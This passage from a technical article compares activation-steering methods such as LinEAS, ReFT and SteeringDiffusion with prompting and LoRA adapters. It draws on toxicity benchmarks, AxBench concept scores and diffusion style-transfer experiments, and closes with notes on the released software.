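where $m$ is an adjustable multiplier. $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows, and their number is the *rank*. For a matrix with 2,304 rows and columns, a correction of rank 2 takes 9,216 numbers instead of 5.3 million. Once $m$ is fixed, the correction can become part of $W$, so LoRA need not slow the model down.

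ReFT (representation fine-tuning) trains a change to the activations instead. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation vector $h$ by

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ picks out a few directions in the space of activations. LoReFT replaces the values along those directions with new ones, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest of the activation $h$ unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ to make the desired replies more probable. LinEAS training, by contrast, only compares activations and doesn't use the model's output.

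Concept Sliders (2023) are LoRA adapters for image generators that change one attribute, such as a person's age, by an adjustable amount. Training uses two opposite descriptions, such as "old" and "young". The adapted network learns to match the original network's prediction plus a multiple of the difference between the original's predictions for the two descriptions. The adapter therefore stores something like guidance in its weights and needs no second prediction when it runs.

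### Prompts and adapters against LinEAS

In the first version of their paper, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues compared LinEAS with a prompt and two kinds of trained adapter. The prompt was the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:", placed before each test prompt.

The stronger adapter was a rank-2 LoRA on the attention layers, trained by reinforcement learning. The model generated continuations, a classifier scored them, and training made the less toxic ones more probable. The classifier was the same RoBERTa model that later measured the toxicity rates, which gave the adapter a large advantage. The researchers describe the adapter as a deliberately strong baseline.

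The table shows toxicity rates, with 32 training sentences for the adapter and 32 per set for LinEAS.

| Model and test prompts | Unsteered | Instruction in the prompt | LinEAS | Adapter trained on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, RealToxicityPrompts | 4.00% | 4.60% | 0.73% | 0.83% |
| DeepSeek-7B, RealToxicityPrompts | 4.30% | 4.20% | 2.30% | 1.97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RealToxicityPrompts | 3.00% | 4.07% | 1.07% | 1.07% |
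| Qwen2.5-7B, RealToxicityPrompts | 3.92% | 6.80% | 1.88% | 1.30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, TET | 13.39% | 12.32% | 4.02% | 3.47% |
| DeepSeek-7B, TET | 18.62% | 15.69% | 12.09% | 5.07% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TET | 23.09% | 21.02% | 12.70% | 7.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TET | 25.16% | 21.22% | 15.39% | 6.59% |

On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction made three of the four models more toxic. The increase was large for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Gemma it was not much bigger than the variation between runs. On TET, the same instruction lowered toxicity in all four models by 8% to 16%, while LinEAS lowered it by 35% to 70%.

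LinEAS was about on par with the adapter on RealToxicityPrompts, but on TET the adapter did better on every model, and on the two 7-billion-parameter models it left less than half as much toxicity. It also kept perplexity and MMLU accuracy about as close to the original as LinEAS did. With 1,024 training sentences the gap grew, with toxicity rates on TET of 1.7% to 5.3% for the adapter and 3.5% to 13.9% for LinEAS. The first version of the paper describes LinEAS as on par with far more involved fine-tuning. In the abstract of the final version, Rodriguez and colleagues more cautiously call it competitive with strongly supervised methods.

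The toxicity rate may overstate the adapter's lead. If the classifier misses politely worded threats, training doesn't discourage them and the toxicity rate doesn't count them. Scoring the same texts with an independent judge would show how much of the lead remains.

ReFT, which learned from the training sentences rather than from a classifier, did much worse. On DeepSeek-7B it lowered toxicity about as much as LinEAS, but MMLU accuracy fell from 48.3% to 35.6% and perplexity rose from 8.5 to 51.6. Training on more sentences did not fix this, as accuracy was only 33.2% with 1,024 sentences.

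The methods also take very different amounts of time to fit:

| Method | Time to fit with 32 sentences |
|---|---|
| ITI | 4 seconds |
| Linear-AcT | 16 seconds |
| LinEAS, 1,000 steps | 564 seconds |
| LoRA trained by reinforcement learning | 5,940 seconds |

The adapter takes more than ten times as long as LinEAS, and these times probably don't include the search for good training settings. But the adapter's 5,940 seconds is only 99 minutes. A developer who needs to suppress insults once, and has a classifier for them, could easily spend that long to get a much lower toxicity rate. Steering makes more sense when there are many behaviours to change, or when no classifier exists.

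### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, in which prompting performed best. They tried to make Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their replies. The 500 concepts for each layer came from machine-written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

The trained methods had up to 144 examples per concept. Half were GPT-4o-mini replies that contained the concept, and half were ordinary replies from the model under test. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which the researchers put before the user's request. This is more careful prompting than in the LinEAS experiments, which used a single fixed sentence.

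Each method then answered ten everyday requests per concept. The researchers tried 14 strengths for the steering methods, chose the best one on five of the requests, and scored the other five. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, as in the HyperSteer experiments, which reused this test. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give

$$\frac{3}{\frac12 + 1 + \frac12} = 1.5,$$

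while a single 0 makes the whole score 0.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
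| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Classifier's normal | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT are about equal. On the larger one, prompting improves by roughly half, while most other methods hardly change. Better instruction-following makes prompts more effective but does not improve the effect of a vector added to the activations.

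Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is far behind prompting and fine-tuning, but the comparison with fine-tuning depends on what counts as steering. They list LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it leaves the weights frozen and changes only the activations. By the definition of activation steering used here, LoReFT is a steering method, and it is the best method after prompting. The main divide in the table is between methods trained on the desired replies and vectors computed from recorded activations. Training on the desired replies doesn't guarantee success, since another vector trained that way averaged only 0.026.

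ReFT-r1, the paper's new method, applies an ordinary steering vector at inference. It is trained both to make the desired replies more probable and to detect the concept from the activations. On average, it scores more than twice as high as the mean-difference method, so much of the weakness of simple steering vectors comes from how researchers compute them.

AxBench also separates detection from steering more clearly than the toxicity experiments do. The classifier's normal vector and the mean difference detect concepts almost equally well (AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942), but the mean difference steers more than twice as effectively. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their average steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

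### Later scores on AxBench

HyperSteer, by Sun and colleagues, later matched prompting on instructions from its training set, though not on unseen ones.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. A feature gets a poor score if its machine-written description is wrong, even if it steers strongly towards something else. They therefore assigned new labels, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball":

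1. For each feature, measure how much of each post activates it.
2. Find the tag that best matches the posts in which the feature is often active.
3. Discard rare tags and features that are unlikely to affect the output.
4. Keep the 50 best matches for each website.

On Gemma 2 9B, features chosen this way scored close to LoRA on several websites and far above their original AxBench results, but still below prompting. When rated only on the concept, they also came close to prompting.

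The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it seems because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original AxBench concepts and did not train it on the new topics. The new topics are probably easier, since the prompting score also rose. Their result shows that some features steer well, which is useful for studying the model, but a user who wants a particular concept may not find it among the 50 best matches.

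### Why prompting fails in one test and wins in the other

The main reason is probably the kind of model. The example commands in the published LinEAS code use Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, without the suffixes that mark instruction-tuned versions. Such a *base model* has learned only to continue text. It treats "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" as the opening of a document rather than a command, and a document that mentions toxicity may well go on to include toxic text. AxBench used models trained to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this can make prompting seem an unfair baseline. But most chatbots have had this training, which gives developers a good reason to use a prompt.

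How well prompting works also depends on the task. It is easy to ask a model to mention baseball, and the model can do so anywhere in its reply. To avoid toxicity when continuing a half-finished abusive sentence, the model has to depart from the most probable continuation. The instruction did help the same models a little on TET, whose prompts read like requests to a chatbot.

The two tests also measure different things. A toxicity rate counts any harmless text as a success, and the utility tests check for damage on unrelated text. AxBench rates every reply for relevance and fluency, so steering scores lower when a strong vector makes the model ignore the request. Wu and colleagues found that models always followed the request less well as steering strength rose.

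Neither test compares the best versions of both approaches. AxBench steers one layer at a time and includes neither Linear-AcT nor LinEAS. The toxicity experiments in the LinEAS paper test only one short instruction. A more useful test for a chatbot would give an instruction-tuned model a carefully written prompt, both alone and combined with LinEAS or a gate.

Such a test should also include users who try to override the prompt. Sun and colleagues give jailbreaks and forgotten instructions as reasons to prefer steering, because a user's text can't simply cancel a vector added by the program. This argument is plausible, but AxBench's everyday requests don't test it.

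### SteeringDiffusion against LoRA and ControlNet

In the HyperTransport experiments, prompting preserved the original content of images better, but people preferred the style of the steered images. In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) compare steering with adapters instead. They mainly use Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 30 denoising steps, so their results are also evidence about whether steering can work over many steps.

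SteeringDiffusion changes the activations as follows:

1. Turn the prompt into one averaged text vector.
2. Pass it through a small trained network that outputs a code $v$ of 16 numbers.
3. For each of nine blocks in the U-Net, use $v$ to compute a multiplier $\gamma$ and an added number $\beta$ for every unit.
4. At denoising step $t$, take the block's normalised activations $\tilde h$ and add

$$\Delta = s\,f(t)\,\left(\gamma(v) \odot \tilde h + \beta(v)\right).$$

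The user sets the strength $s$, and $s = 0$ gives exactly the original model. The function $f(t)$ keeps the change small in the early steps, which mostly determine the layout, and increases it in the later steps, which refine texture and style. Unlike a HyperTransport map, this map depends on the prompt and the step, but it still applies the same numbers at every grid position.

The method is trained more like an adapter than like LinEAS. It learns to predict the noise added to about 250 example pictures of a style. The 5,000 training steps take about 20 minutes on one graphics card. The method has 0.88 million trainable parameters, and Wu and Summa compare it with a LoRA of nearly the same size (0.80 million) trained on the same Art Nouveau pictures.

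The *style shift* measures how much closer steering moves an image to the average CLIP vector of real pictures in the target style. To make the comparison fair, the researchers compared the two methods at settings where their images were about equally similar to the unsteered image.

| Similarity to the unsteered image, SteeringDiffusion | Similarity, LoRA | Style shift, SteeringDiffusion | Style shift, LoRA |
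|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

SteeringDiffusion's style shift is 33%, 41% and 80% larger than LoRA's in the three pairs compared, whereas the paper's introduction gives 30% to 36%. The pair that gives the 80% figure is not well matched, because SteeringDiffusion changed the image more than LoRA did. Interpolating between SteeringDiffusion's two strongest settings gives a style shift of about 0.042 at LoRA's similarity of 0.877, which would reduce the advantage to about 67%.

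The style also grew steadily with $s$ for all four styles tested, and for the two tried on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. LoRA's style shift rose steadily at low and medium multipliers but became erratic at high ones, so LoRA also has a usable strength control within that lower range. The experiments leave out Concept Sliders, which are LoRA adapters trained to provide this kind of control and would have been a more demanding baseline.

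SteeringDiffusion also saves less time than the paper claims when it describes training as about twice as fast as with LoRA. The reported times are 92 milliseconds per step for SteeringDiffusion and 125 for LoRA, a reduction of about a quarter. Generation takes about 8% longer than with the unsteered model.

ControlNet, which here adds a trained branch of 361 million parameters to the generator, disrupted the picture's content far more for the same amount of style. But people normally use ControlNet to make a picture follow an outline or a pose, so learning a style from 250 pictures is a poor test of its strengths. It can control where things go, which SteeringDiffusion has not been shown to do.

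Wu and Summa tested only artistic styles and scored all the results automatically. They acknowledge that they had no human raters and that objects and layout would need separate tests.

### Software and practical use

Apple has published the LinEAS code, with commands for text and images. The program records activations, learns the maps, generates outputs at several strengths and evaluates them. Users need Python. Some models and the TET prompts also require an access token from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. A script downloads RealToxicityPrompts, the Jigsaw comments and the COCO captions.

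The text commands can run on an Nvidia graphics card or, more slowly, on a Mac. The developers tested the image commands on a single A100, a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory. They also found that 50 training steps with a higher learning rate were enough for most image concepts, instead of the 1,000 in the paper. That should make it much quicker to try a new style.

Wu and colleagues released the AxBench code, its training data and ready-made vectors for some 16,000 concepts. Each machine-written example cost less than $0.00006, so the examples for one concept cost under a cent. The HyperSteer code is in the same collection. Sun and colleagues trained each version of HyperSteer on one 80-gigabyte A100. Jørgensen and Hansen also published their code. For most of the websites, their full procedure takes up to a day on H100 hardware, but for some it can run on an RTX 4090, a consumer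 graphics card.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with sparse autoencoder features as "controlled damage" to the model, and therefore consider it more useful for research than for production. Their scores support this view where a prompt works, but provide less evidence about cases where it doesn't, such as a base model that treats the instruction as more text to continue.
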